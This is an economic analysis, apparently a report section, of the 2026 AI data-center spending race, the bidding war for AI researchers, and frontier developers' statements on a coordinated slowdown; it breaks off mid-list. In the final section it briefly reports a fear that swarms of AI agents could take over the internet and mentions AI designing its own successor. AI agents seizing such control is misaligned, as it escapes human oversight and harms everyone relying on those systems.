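| Company | July–September 2026, in $ billion | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210.2 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Fitzgerald puts the four companies' spending for all of 2024 at about $250 billion. *从“囚徒困境”到“反身性”*, an article by 龙玥 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives totals for those four plus Apple of $227 billion in 2024 and $391 billion in 2025. Its 2024 total is lower despite the extra company, probably because Fitzgerald includes equipment on finance leases, which are long rentals that work like purchases on credit.

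For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion unless the industry slows down. Spending by the four plus Oracle and SpaceX had already reached an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Klein's *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026).

Klein also notes that business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center construction equaled 2.5 percent of US output in the third quarter, compared with a stable average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024.

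The companies' capital spending totals include some spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending, and its plan for the year also covers robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. But the totals leave out much of what the companies have promised to pay later. Meta is contributing only a fifth of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and will then rent them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has $1.08 trillion of commitments running past 2031, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. That is more than five times its planned capital spending for 2026.

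### Spending more than the business brings in

Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon (2026) reported that its operations brought in $168.3 billion over the latter year, but its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion.

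Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter but had a negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion. The two figures differ partly because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. Alphabet's profit reflected only $8.4 billion of depreciation, while its capital spending was $51.4 billion, or 121 percent of the cash from its operations. A European fine and a build-up of inventory also reduced its cash that quarter. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

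Microsoft still has positive free cash flow, as 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) reports. Oracle is in a weaker position. In the year to May 2026, its capital spending was $55.7 billion and its operations brought in only $32 billion.

Companies that depend on borrowing can't decide alone how long to keep spending. 龙玥 quotes an investor known as Citrini, who argues that the boom was safer when large companies paid for it with their own cash. Now a change of mood among investors could cut off the money even if people were using AI more than ever. Lenders could therefore force all the rivals to slow down together, which they could not arrange among themselves. But by then the companies would have spent most of the money.

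### Why rivals may build too much

Companies have to order chips, buildings and electricity years before they know how many customers they will have. In a report that 龙玥 cites, the analyst Amin Mrini argues that by the time demand shows up in revenue, it is too late to start building.

Some idle capacity doesn't prove that a company made a mistake, because even a company without rivals can profit from building more than it expects to need. Suppose a unit of capacity costs $30 and brings in $100 if customers want it. Another unit is worth building as long as the chance that customers will want it is above 30 percent. If demand could be anywhere from 50 to 150 units, with every amount equally likely, the company should build 120 units, although average demand is only 100.

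Rivalry makes a shortage more expensive. A customer that a company turns away may switch to a rival for good. If that raises the cost of running short from $100 to $200 per unit, the company should build 135 units. The extra $100 is business stealing, because the rival gains the customer that the company loses. If both companies build more to avoid losing customers to each other, their combined capacity will exceed what is best for the two of them.

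A company may also build capacity to discourage competitors. The economists Michael Spence, in 1977, and Avinash Dixit, in 1980, studied established firms that use large capacity to keep newcomers out. Dixit showed that this works only if the established firm would use the capacity once a newcomer arrived. It often would, because after paying for construction, it needs only to cover its running costs.

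For example, suppose that the price of a unit of computing power is $100 minus $1 for every unit on sale, and that a unit costs $30 to build and $10 to run. A company alone in the market would earn the most by building 30 units, which would sell for $70 each and bring a profit of $900. A newcomer that must pay $150 to get started could then add 15 units, which would lower the price to $55, and make a profit of $75. If the established company built 36 units instead, the newcomer would lose at least $6 by entering, so it would stay out. The established company would then make $864, compared with $450 if it built 30 units and the newcomer entered.

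When two companies are already in the market, each may build to keep the other small. If each builds 30 units, the price falls to $40 and neither makes any profit. With 15 units each, they would have shared a profit of $900. Yet both companies would run all their machines, since the price is well above the running cost. Overbuilding may therefore show up as low prices instead of idle chips, so busy data centers don't prove that their owners have avoided it. Customers would gain $1,350 from the lower prices, more than the $900 the two companies lose.

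The price of computing power has not fallen in this way so far, and the companies say they are building to meet demand. They would probably say so even if they also meant to deter rivals. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". This suggests he would accept a slower build-out if one were possible, although he attributed the hurry to the size of the opportunity, not to competition.

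The investment firm Cornell Capital Group goes further and calls the spending a prisoner's dilemma, in a report that 龙玥 cites. Like Dasdan, it argues that heavy spending is a company's better choice whatever its rivals do, but this doesn't show that all the companies would prefer joint restraint, as a prisoner's dilemma requires. A company that expects demand to absorb all the new capacity would not prefer it.

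### A shortage now, and forecasts of a glut

AI companies are short of chips, memory and data centers in late 2026, so a glut is still only a forecast. A lack of computing power has held back Microsoft's AI business for years, and Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon's Andy Jassy says customers take up new capacity almost as fast as the company installs it.

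In *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, MacCarthy (2026) accepts that there is a shortage but expects it to be temporary. Investors put their money wherever they think they can earn the most, even if together they build more than customers will pay for. In his view, this happened with railroads and internet cables and is now happening with AI. He expects a crash large enough to damage the whole economy, and thinks American policymakers have no good way to prevent it.

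Some of the apparent demand is false. Companies may ask several utilities to power a single data center, which makes one project look like several. MacCarthy writes that utilities have begun to remove these "phantom" projects from their waiting lists. He also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that data center capacity will double in 2027.

But the Morgan Stanley forecasts that MacCarthy cites show the shortage growing. The bank expects demand of about 56 gigawatts in 2027 and 86 in 2028, and new capacity of 51 and 68 gigawatts, so the shortage would rise from 5 gigawatts to 18. Texas and New York have halted new AI data centers, and developers have canceled projects worth $260 billion in 2026, which also makes a surplus less likely in the next two years. MacCarthy's glut would have to come later, or start with a fall in demand that Morgan Stanley does not forecast.

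The best argument against a glut is that use is growing quickly. Google's services processed 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, about 330 times as many. Anthropic's revenue from AI services rose from $1.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year to $31 billion a quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and Amazon's rose by 39 percent.

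Cloud revenue is weaker evidence of lasting demand than revenue from businesses and individuals who use AI, because some cloud revenue comes from developers in the same race. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI, which is still running large operating losses, also buys from Amazon. If investors stopped supporting the developers, cloud companies would lose important customers just as their new data centers were opening.

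That revenue would have to keep growing very fast. The consulting firm Bain estimates that the build-out needs $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to be profitable, according to the AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*. Mrini estimates $2.9 trillion for AI computing alone, assuming that companies want a 15 percent return before tax and that spending keeps rising at the planned rate through 2027. To reach that from about $211 billion, revenue would have to grow by 68 percent a year for five years. Google's cloud business is growing faster than that, but Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by just over 40 percent in each of the next two years. Mrini's target would be lower if companies cut their spending plans.

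### When each task needs less computing

Improvements in AI software could leave data centers idle even while more people use AI. Meta expects to make Muse, its personal AI agent, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If each request needs a tenth of the computing power, Meta will need ten times as many requests to keep the same machines busy.

Whether more efficient AI reduces total computing depends on how much use rises when costs fall. Citrini cites data from Anthropic suggesting that when the cost of a task falls by 10 percent, use rises by about 3 percent. If the cost falls because the task needs 10 percent less computing, total computing falls to 0.9 × 1.03, or about 93 percent of its earlier level. Use would have to rise by more than 11 percent for total computing to grow.

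If use responded to cost at the rate Citrini cites, a tenfold fall in costs would roughly double use and reduce the computing power needed by about four fifths. But if each 10 percent fall in cost raised use by 15 percent, the same tenfold fall would increase use 21-fold, and customers would need about twice as much computing power. The second case is an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it.

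The growth in tokens suggests that demand rose greatly as costs fell. But better models and new products also increased use, so this growth doesn't measure the response to cost alone. The 3 percent figure may understate that response by capturing how people adjust their current tasks but not entirely new uses that become affordable.

Even if demand for computing grows, data center owners may not benefit. Mrini points out that the gains could go to the companies that make models and applications. Better chips can also hurt owners of older ones. If a new chip does the same work at half the cost, the price of computing will tend to fall toward that lower cost, and owners of older chips will have to accept it.

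### What railroads and fiber left behind

American railroad investors lost heavily in the crashes of the late nineteenth century. After the panic of 1893, bankrupt companies held a quarter of the country's track, according to the Cornell Capital report. Manufacturers, farmers and merchants gained from the cheaper transport.

In the late 1990s, companies put more than $500 billion into fiber-optic cables and wireless networks, much of it borrowed. According to The New Republic's *What If Tech Execs Don’t Really Need All These Data Centers?*, they relied partly on a false claim that the internet was doubling in size every hundred days, which businesses and even the US Department of Commerce repeated. By 2002, more than 23 large telecoms companies had filed for bankruptcy, investors had lost about $2 trillion in market value, and less than 5 percent of the installed fiber was in use. The cheap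 network capacity later helped video streaming and cloud computing grow.

The $2 trillion does not measure waste, because share prices can fall while the cables stay intact, and whoever buys a bankrupt company's network cheaply gains part of what its investors lost.

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has defended overinvestment in AI by arguing that it will leave the country with productive technology. Tech Policy Press' *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* replies that most of the investment may be wasted because language models may not lead to much more capable AI. Paid use has grown since then, which makes that reply less convincing. A better objection to Bezos is that chips don't last as long as cables or railroad track.

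About 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went to data centers, whose parts have expected lives of seven to 40 years. If $100 billion of these assets, split in the same proportions, stood unused for five years and lost value evenly over their expected lives, the servers and networking equipment would be worth about $11 billion and the data centers at most $31 billion. Microsoft's spending has shifted even further toward short-lived equipment. 陆涵之 (2026) reports in *微软最新财报出炉* that such equipment accounted for about three quarters of Microsoft's spending in the third quarter, up from one half a year earlier.

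Servers' short lives also limit how long excess capacity can last. A company with too many servers can stop buying and let the old ones wear out, whereas unused fiber can compete with new fiber for decades. Buildings and power connections would remain useful to anyone who wanted to install newer chips.

### Did the 1990s surplus cause the later slump?

*Investment, Overhang, and Tax Policy* (Desai and Goolsbee, 2004), the best-known study of capital overhang, casts doubt on the idea that an investment boom must end in a long slump. It examines the United States after the boom of the 1990s. Business investment rose from its usual 12 percent of national output to more than 16 percent in the late 1990s, then fell sharply after 2000. Many people thought companies had stopped buying equipment because they already had too much.

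If so, the industries that had expanded most should have cut back most. Desai and Goolsbee tested this by estimating

ln(I₂₀₀₂/I₂₀₀₀) = α + β · ln(I₁₉₉₉/I₁₉₉₄)

for 81 industries, where I is an industry's investment in equipment in a given year. A β of −1 would mean that industries gave back all the extra growth they had gained in the boom. The estimate was −0.08, and statistically it could have been zero. It implies that an industry whose investment had doubled would then cut only about 6 percent more than one whose investment had stayed flat.

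Desai and Goolsbee found similarly weak links across 34 types of equipment and buildings, and across more than 3,000 companies. The link was strong only in manufacturing, with a β of −0.53. But manufacturing made up only about 22 percent of equipment investment, and the link was at least as strong for growth before 1997 as in the bubble years. They therefore suspect that it reflects the long decline of American manufacturing.

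In comments published with the paper, the economist John Leahy doubts that these tests can detect an overhang. If bad news had left every company with too much equipment, all of them would have cut back together, and comparing them would not reveal the overhang. Companies that invest heavily may also be the ones that already had too little equipment. And a company that can't sell its surplus may appear to cut its investment less than others, even though it has the largest overhang.

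The study shows that the size of a company's or an industry's boom in the 1990s was a poor predictor of its later cuts, but it doesn't show that companies avoided overbuilding. AI spending is concentrated in a few companies and a few kinds of equipment, so averages across the economy are a particularly uncertain guide to it.

### How installed capacity affects restraint

Coordinated restraint saves developers less money once they have built their data centers. In the $100 billion game, each developer keeps $45 billion on average if both hold back and $25 billion if both race. If both have already spent the $25 billion that racing requires and then leave the extra capacity unused, each still has an even chance of the prize and still keeps $25 billion on average. They then have no commercial reason to stop together, although a shared hazard could still give them a reason.

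Contracts have a similar effect before construction is finished. Anthropic's plan to spend $518 billion depends largely on deals it cannot cancel, according to a Reuters report that MacCarthy cites. If Anthropic slowed its research, it would still have to pay and would need other uses for the computing power.

While computing power is scarce, a developer that pauses research can easily use its chips to serve customers or rent them to another company. In a glut, it could do neither, so using the chips for research would cost it only electricity and maintenance. Racing would then become cheaper just when developers were losing money on their investments.

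Computing power can also build up during a pause and speed progress afterwards. Suppose that computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, that the speed of research is proportional to it, and that an advance would take two years without a pause. If developers stop for the first year but keep installing chips, they will have four times as much computing power when they restart. They will then need about 1.1 years to finish, so the one-year pause delays the advance by only about six weeks.

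If more computing power is less useful than that, the delay is longer. With a "stepping on toes" parameter of 0.5, for example, the same pause delays the advance by about four months. Researchers may also need to run experiments that more chips cannot speed up. But they could use some of the idle computing power for safety work during the pause.

Developers might build more slowly, since a pause could make investors doubt how much computing power developers would need. But customers would keep using existing models, and the companies would still have orders to honor. A limit on installing new chips would prevent the build-up and make the delay last the full year. It would also leave companies paying for chips and buildings they could not use, unless the agreement gave them time to change their contracts.

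## Pay and hiring records: the bidding for AI researchers

A developer can order more chips, but few people have led the training of a large model. One recruiter puts the number in China at about 200, according to Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. Developers bid for the same few people, which can push a researcher's pay well above what their work adds to the company that hires them.

### Paying 40 for someone who adds 10

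Suppose a researcher is about to join one of two developers. The researcher's work will raise the hirer's profits by $10 million and lower the rival's by $30 million. The rival can lose more than the hirer gains if it has to cut prices to keep its customers, who then receive the difference.

Suppose each of two developers gains $10 million by hiring a researcher and loses $30 million if its rival does. Each is then $40 million better off hiring the researcher than losing them to the rival, so each will pay up to that much, four times what the researcher adds. If the bidding goes that far, the winner pays $40 million for a $10 million gain and ends up $30 million worse off, the same as the loser.

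The table compares this with two alternatives, on the assumption that the researcher could also earn $5 million in an unrelated field by doing work worth that much.

| Result, in $ million | Hirer | Rival | Researcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developers bid against each other | −30 | −30 | 40 | −20 |
| They agree to pay only 5 | 5 | −30 | 5 | −20 |
| The researcher works in another field | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

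The total is the same in the first two rows because the high pay is a transfer from the developers to the researcher. Hiring the researcher leaves the three of them with 25 less in total than in the third row, whatever the pay. Society still gains if the developers' customers benefit by more than 25.

The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026) describes the real market in similar terms in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, arguing that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the researcher. But a researcher can be worth a great deal even to a company with no rivals. Someone who made OpenAI's $5 billion of research computing in 2024 1 percent more useful would have been worth $50 million to the company. Pay records don't show how much of an offer is for the researcher's work and how much is for keeping that work from a competitor.

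### Where the real waste can arise

Pay is a transfer, but companies also use up time and effort competing for people. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, visited candidates at home, sometimes bringing homemade soup, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, spent eight months persuading a Google DeepMind executive to lead ByteDance's AI work.

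Companies also pay to protect themselves against losing staff. A ByteDance employee says in the Wallstreetcn article that the company's model division, Seed, keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas. If a rival hires away one team, the other can take over. Unless the two teams try different approaches, the second is mostly a backup, and its members could have worked on something else.

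Some hiring is meant to weaken a rival. A person at another large Chinese company describes a plan to approach a competitor's ten most important people one by one. The company would hire those willing to move and help the others find investors for their own businesses, since the competitor would lose them either way. In the example above, a developer would pay up to $30 million for a researcher it had no use for, to keep them from its rival. If that researcher then sat idle, society would lose whatever they could have produced elsewhere.

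Departures can also break up teams that work well together. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind. Rivals are only partly responsible for the breakup, because DeepMind moved most of the authors to other projects.

Secrecy makes rivals repeat one another's research, and it can also drive researchers away. In 2025 DeepMind began holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months so that competitors would not benefit from them. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, thinks the new rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers who want to publish.

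Universities also lose researchers to industry. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. By 2021 the top 1 percent in industry earned $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the top 1 percent in universities (both in 2015 dollars).

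After leaving a university permanently, researchers published 65 percent fewer papers a year on average and obtained more than six times as many patents. Other people can build freely on a paper but may need a license to use a patented invention, so the move can reduce the benefit to others even if the researcher produces just as much. The move is not necessarily a loss, since industry has computing power that universities lack. The data end before the largest pay offers, so they don't cover the effect of the recent bidding on universities.

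### How bidding can change what people work on

Competition for staff may also distort the work itself. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) shows this with a mathematical model in which employees do two kinds of work. Employers can easily measure one kind, such as sales or trading profits. The other is harder to measure and includes managing risks, helping colleagues and investing in the long term. A large bonus for the first kind draws effort away from the second.

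Employers in the model offer large bonuses anyway because they can't tell who is skilled. Suppose a company pays every researcher $500,000 a year, and a rival offers $200,000 plus $50,000 for each measurable result. A researcher who expects ten results would earn $700,000 at the rival and moves, while one who expects five would earn $450,000 and stays. The first company loses its best people unless it also ties pay to results. Once it does, researchers at both companies have less reason to do work that isn't measured.

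Bénabou and Tirole find that an employer without competitors makes bonuses too small, because it wants to keep more of what skilled people produce. Strong competition makes them too large, and the resulting loss can be greater than under a single employer. A moderate amount of competition works best. Each firm would like to defer more pay, or to reclaim it if results turn out badly, but doing so alone would put it at a disadvantage. A legal cap on bonuses can help, unless employers turn to less efficient ways of attracting the best people.

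In an AI company, the neglected work could include safety checks and careful testing of other people's results. The argument is weaker for famous researchers, because in the model, competition raises only fixed pay when employers can see how skilled people are. It applies better to staff with few public achievements, and secrecy may be making such staff more common. The evidence in *Bonus Culture* comes largely from finance and executive pay, so it is still unclear whether bidding has distorted AI research in this way.

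### Meta's offers and the $100 million dispute

In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees bonuses of $100 million, according to *Zuckerberg Poached Long List of Top AI Talent for Meta*. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta's Andrew Bosworth told staff that $100 million was the total pay for some new hires, not a signing bonus. The same article cites a Wired report that the $100 million was the first year's pay in larger multi-year deals. According to 宁明亮Seerning, a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size, while Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta was making such offers and called them cheap compared with the value at stake.

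The two sides disagree more about the form of the pay than about whether Meta offered very large sums. The form matters because a signing bonus rewards people for joining, whereas a package spread over several years also rewards them for staying. Some of Meta's packages were worth up to $300 million over four years. Recipients could turn much of this pay into cash sooner than they could with the stock options that other companies release over many years.

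The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab. It could have reached $1.5 billion under certain conditions, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає компанію Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026). He turned it down, later joined Meta on undisclosed terms, and left for Anthropic in September 2026. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had put off leaving until Meta launched its new models and Muse assistant.

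These sums are enormous for one person but small compared with the cost of data centers. If Meta paid 50 people $100 million each in a year, it would spend $5 billion, less than 4 percent of its planned capital spending for 2026. Bidding for star researchers alone is therefore unlikely to account for much of the developers' combined loss.

### Stock, retention awards and partial acquisitions

Stock lets companies offer more than they can pay in cash, and employees who leave early usually give up the shares they haven't earned. But employees of private companies need a buyer for their shares before they have money to spend. In October 2025, more than 600 OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, an average of roughly $11 million each, and 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each.

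ByteDance tried to keep its staff by spending 35 percent more on bonuses in late 2025 and setting aside more for raises. It also gives its AI employees special "Doubao shares", named after its chatbot, and offers to buy them back. Retention awards go partly to people who would have stayed anyway, so they can cost a company more than matching a few outside offers.

Large companies have also hired the leaders of startups and licensed the technology instead of buying the startups outright, as Microsoft did with Inflection and Google with Character.AI. 宁明亮Seerning lists deals worth more than $40 billion in total, including these:

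| Buyer | Startup | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Inflection AI | $650 million |
| Amazon | Adept | about $330 million |
| Google | Character.AI | $2.7 billion |
| Google | Windsurf | about $2.4 billion |
| Meta | Scale AI | $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake |
| Nvidia | Groq | $20 billion |

These payments also bought licenses or, in Scale AI's case, shares, so they aren't simply the price of researchers. They can be good for founders and bad for the people left behind. Inflection's early investors got back 1.1 to 1.5 times their money, but ordinary employees' options were worth almost nothing, according to an analysis by the investment firm Founder Collective. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, two years after Google rehired its founders.

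The deals also avoided the full review that US law requires for large mergers. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, announced in January 2026 that it would examine such deals, but it had reached no conclusion by early November.

### Who moved in 2026

In June 2026 Google lost two of its best-known researchers within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. In August Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop.

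Some people have moved several times. Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI and then joined Meta, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026). *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions* (Invezz, 2026) reports that Meta had hired five founding members of Thinking Machines by April 2026. Meta has also lost several of its expensive recruits soon after they arrived, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

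Money is only one reason for these moves. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) also cites access to computing power, a company's chances of leading the field and whether researchers trust its leaders. DeepMind employees told Nolan about low morale and frustration with Google's position in the race, as well as rivals' cash offers and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

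### The count of 778 hired and 785 lost

Meta hired 778 research scientists over twelve months and lost 785, according to a count compiled in August 2026 by People in AI, an organization that analyzes LinkedIn data. The net loss of seven is widely repeated and suggests that Meta's spending achieved nothing. People in AI selects people by keywords in their self-written profiles, and 宁明亮Seerning, who relays the figures, warns that they are good only for rough comparisons between companies.

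People in AI puts Meta's yearly departure rate at about 19 percent, which implies a group of roughly 4,100 research scientists. A net loss of seven is tiny by comparison, and an error of 1 percent in either count could turn it into a gain. If the counts are roughly right, Meta had to recruit nearly 800 people to keep the group the same size.

Zeki's figures look quite different. Nolan reports that Meta gained three people for each one it lost in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Zeki covers a different period and counts research engineers and several other technical jobs as well as research scientists. According to People in AI, Anthropic's research group grew by about 150 percent in a year and nearly three quarters of its members were new, which implies only five or six arrivals for every departure, compared with Zeki's 22. Both sources put Anthropic well ahead of Meta,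 but neither gives a reliable net figure.

Even an exact count wouldn't show that the famous offers failed, because it would include hundreds of scientists who never received one. It also wouldn't show how many more would have left without higher pay, or how many of those who left went to competitors. Klaric (2026) reports in *The Pulse* that Meta's leaders had planned to shrink teams by 60 percent before Zuckerberg changed his mind, and that the episode left morale low.

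Meta also had high turnover before its hiring spree. In early June 2025, Fortune (2025) cited a study by the investment firm SignalFire that found Meta kept 64 percent of its recent hires, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI, 78 percent at DeepMind and 80 percent at Anthropic.

### Pay in China

Chinese companies pay less than Meta's largest offers, but pay has risen at every level. Wallstreetcn gives these figures:

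| Group | Pay in yuan | Approximate pay in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| A few people in each company's model team | 100 million or more a year | $14 million |
| 10 to 20 people at each large company | more than 10 million a year | $1.4 million |
| The best new graduates, a few dozen per company | 5 million or more a year | $700,000 |
| Most researchers who train models | 2–3 million a year | $280,000–$420,000 |
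| Doctoral interns in important areas | 5,000–6,000 a day | $700–$830 |

Two years earlier, doctoral interns earned about 10,000 yuan a month, which they can now earn in two days.

*Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* suggests that more people have reached the second level. It reports that specialists with three to five years of experience at ByteDance's Seed, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI commonly receive 10 million yuan a year, and that an offer below 20 million is unlikely to tempt a senior DeepSeek researcher. Much of this comes from recruiters, who may hear mostly about the highest offers.

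One company's bid can raise pay across the industry. Late in 2025, a large technology company offered engineers at leading AI startups triple their salaries. The startups had to raise pay to about 10 million yuan to keep them, so the bidding also transferred money to engineers who never moved.

### What is gained when people move

Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, including knowledge of what failed. Wallstreetcn reports that one full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing power. If a recruit earning 10 million yuan a year helps a new employer avoid a failed experiment costing 50 million, the saving covers five years of the recruit's pay.

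In 2024 ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had led Alibaba's training of models that handle images and video as well as text. He helped ByteDance make rapid progress and later develop Seedance, its successful video model. Such a move may hurt the former employer, but it reduces duplicated research and gives customers another good product. Methods can spread even before anyone changes jobs, because some candidates interviewing at rival companies reportedly reveal how their current team works.

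Bidding can also move people to where they are more useful. If the researcher in the first example would add 15 to one developer and 10 to the other, the first would pay up to 45 and outbid the second. This can fail when one developer has more to lose from being outbid. If the second stood to lose 40 instead of 30, it would pay up to 50 and win, even though the researcher would add less there.

High pay rewards scarce skill and, in the long run, encourages more people to acquire it. Bénabou and Tirole note that workers have more reason to invest in their skills when competition prevents an employer from keeping most of the gain. A larger supply of researchers would eventually ease the shortage that drove up pay.

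### The Silicon Valley no-poaching case

From about 2005 to 2009, several technology companies secretly agreed not to recruit one another's employees. In September 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar. Its complaint described five agreements, each between two of these companies, not to "cold call" each other's staff, that is, approach employees who hadn't applied for a job. Apple was party to three of the agreements.

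Employees could still apply to the other companies themselves. But people learn from cold calls what they could earn elsewhere, which helps them bargain even if they stay. The companies took the agreements seriously. In 2007 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, complained to Google's Eric Schmidt that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer, and Google fired the recruiter. The head of Palm, a maker of handheld devices, rejected a similar proposal from Jobs and told him it was probably illegal.

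The six companies settled with the Justice Department at once, without admitting wrongdoing, and accepted a five-year ban on such agreements. The film company Lucasfilm accepted similar terms that December. The settlements included no fines and no money for employees.

A former Lucasfilm engineer sued all seven companies in 2011, and the case grew to cover about 64,000 technical workers. The workers' economic expert estimated that they had lost about $3 billion in pay. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. The other four companies offered $324.5 million in 2014, but Judge Lucy Koh rejected the sum as too low, and in 2015 she approved a settlement of $415 million. The settlements totaled $435 million, which was about $6,800 per worker before legal fees and about one seventh of the estimated loss. The economist Matthew Gibson later used salaries that employees had reported on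 Glassdoor to estimate that the agreements had reduced pay at the companies by 5.6 percent.

The second row of the table in the opening example describes such an agreement. The two developers together save 35 compared with bidding, and the researcher loses 35. Real agreements may also save recruiters' time and prevent some hiring meant only to hurt a rival. But they keep people out of jobs where they would be more useful and slow the spread of methods between companies. These agreements can be a Pareto improvement for the employers while making their employees worse off.

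Companies that stay outside such agreements can also undermine them. Facebook declined to limit its recruiting from Google. In late 2010, while it was losing people to Facebook, Google announced a raise of at least 10 percent for all its staff.

AI developers that agreed to limit researchers' pay could break the same law. Agreements to slow AI development raise separate antitrust questions. A developer is still free to stop bidding on its own. Anthropic publicly refused to match Meta's offers, and its research staff still grew faster than its main rivals' did.

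## What developers have said and agreed about slowing down

In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all publicly supported slower AI development. If every developer really prefers coordinated restraint to the present race, the race is Pareto-inefficient among them. Their statements are the most direct evidence of what they prefer, but most come with conditions, and a company can gain from calling for restraint even if it does not want to slow down itself.

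### Offers to slow down if others do

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said that slower progress would be better and would require coordination.

Anthropic made a more exact offer in June, in an essay about AI that can design and build its own successor. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the company wrote that it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading rivals did so too and it could verify that they had. It set out what a meaningful pause would need:

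- Several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, stop under the same conditions.
- Each can verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement specifies what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

These are the preferences of a player in an assurance game, who wants restraint only if the others are restrained too. Anthropic argued that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and could leave everyone less safe if the least careful developers caught up. But the offer did not oblige Anthropic to do anything, because "expect" is weaker than a promise and nobody could yet verify such a pause.

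Critics doubted that self-improving AI was close, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. A developer that shares their doubts sees less shared danger and has less reason to accept the offer.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

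One signer, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. It matters in an assurance game because a developer that wants restraint may still race if it thinks its rivals doubt its intentions.

One of the main criticisms of the statement, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. This misses the signers' point that competitive pressure keeps each company from slowing down alone. The criticism applies better to waiting for the government before designing ways to verify a slowdown. Schulman himself wanted developers to start that design work voluntarily.

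### Amodei's essay of September 12

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An Anthropic researcher had resigned that week with a public warning about AI, and members of Congress were demanding action. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. He feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

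He proposed three steps, which Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, summarizes:

1. AI companies bring in outside evaluators to check that they are working responsibly.
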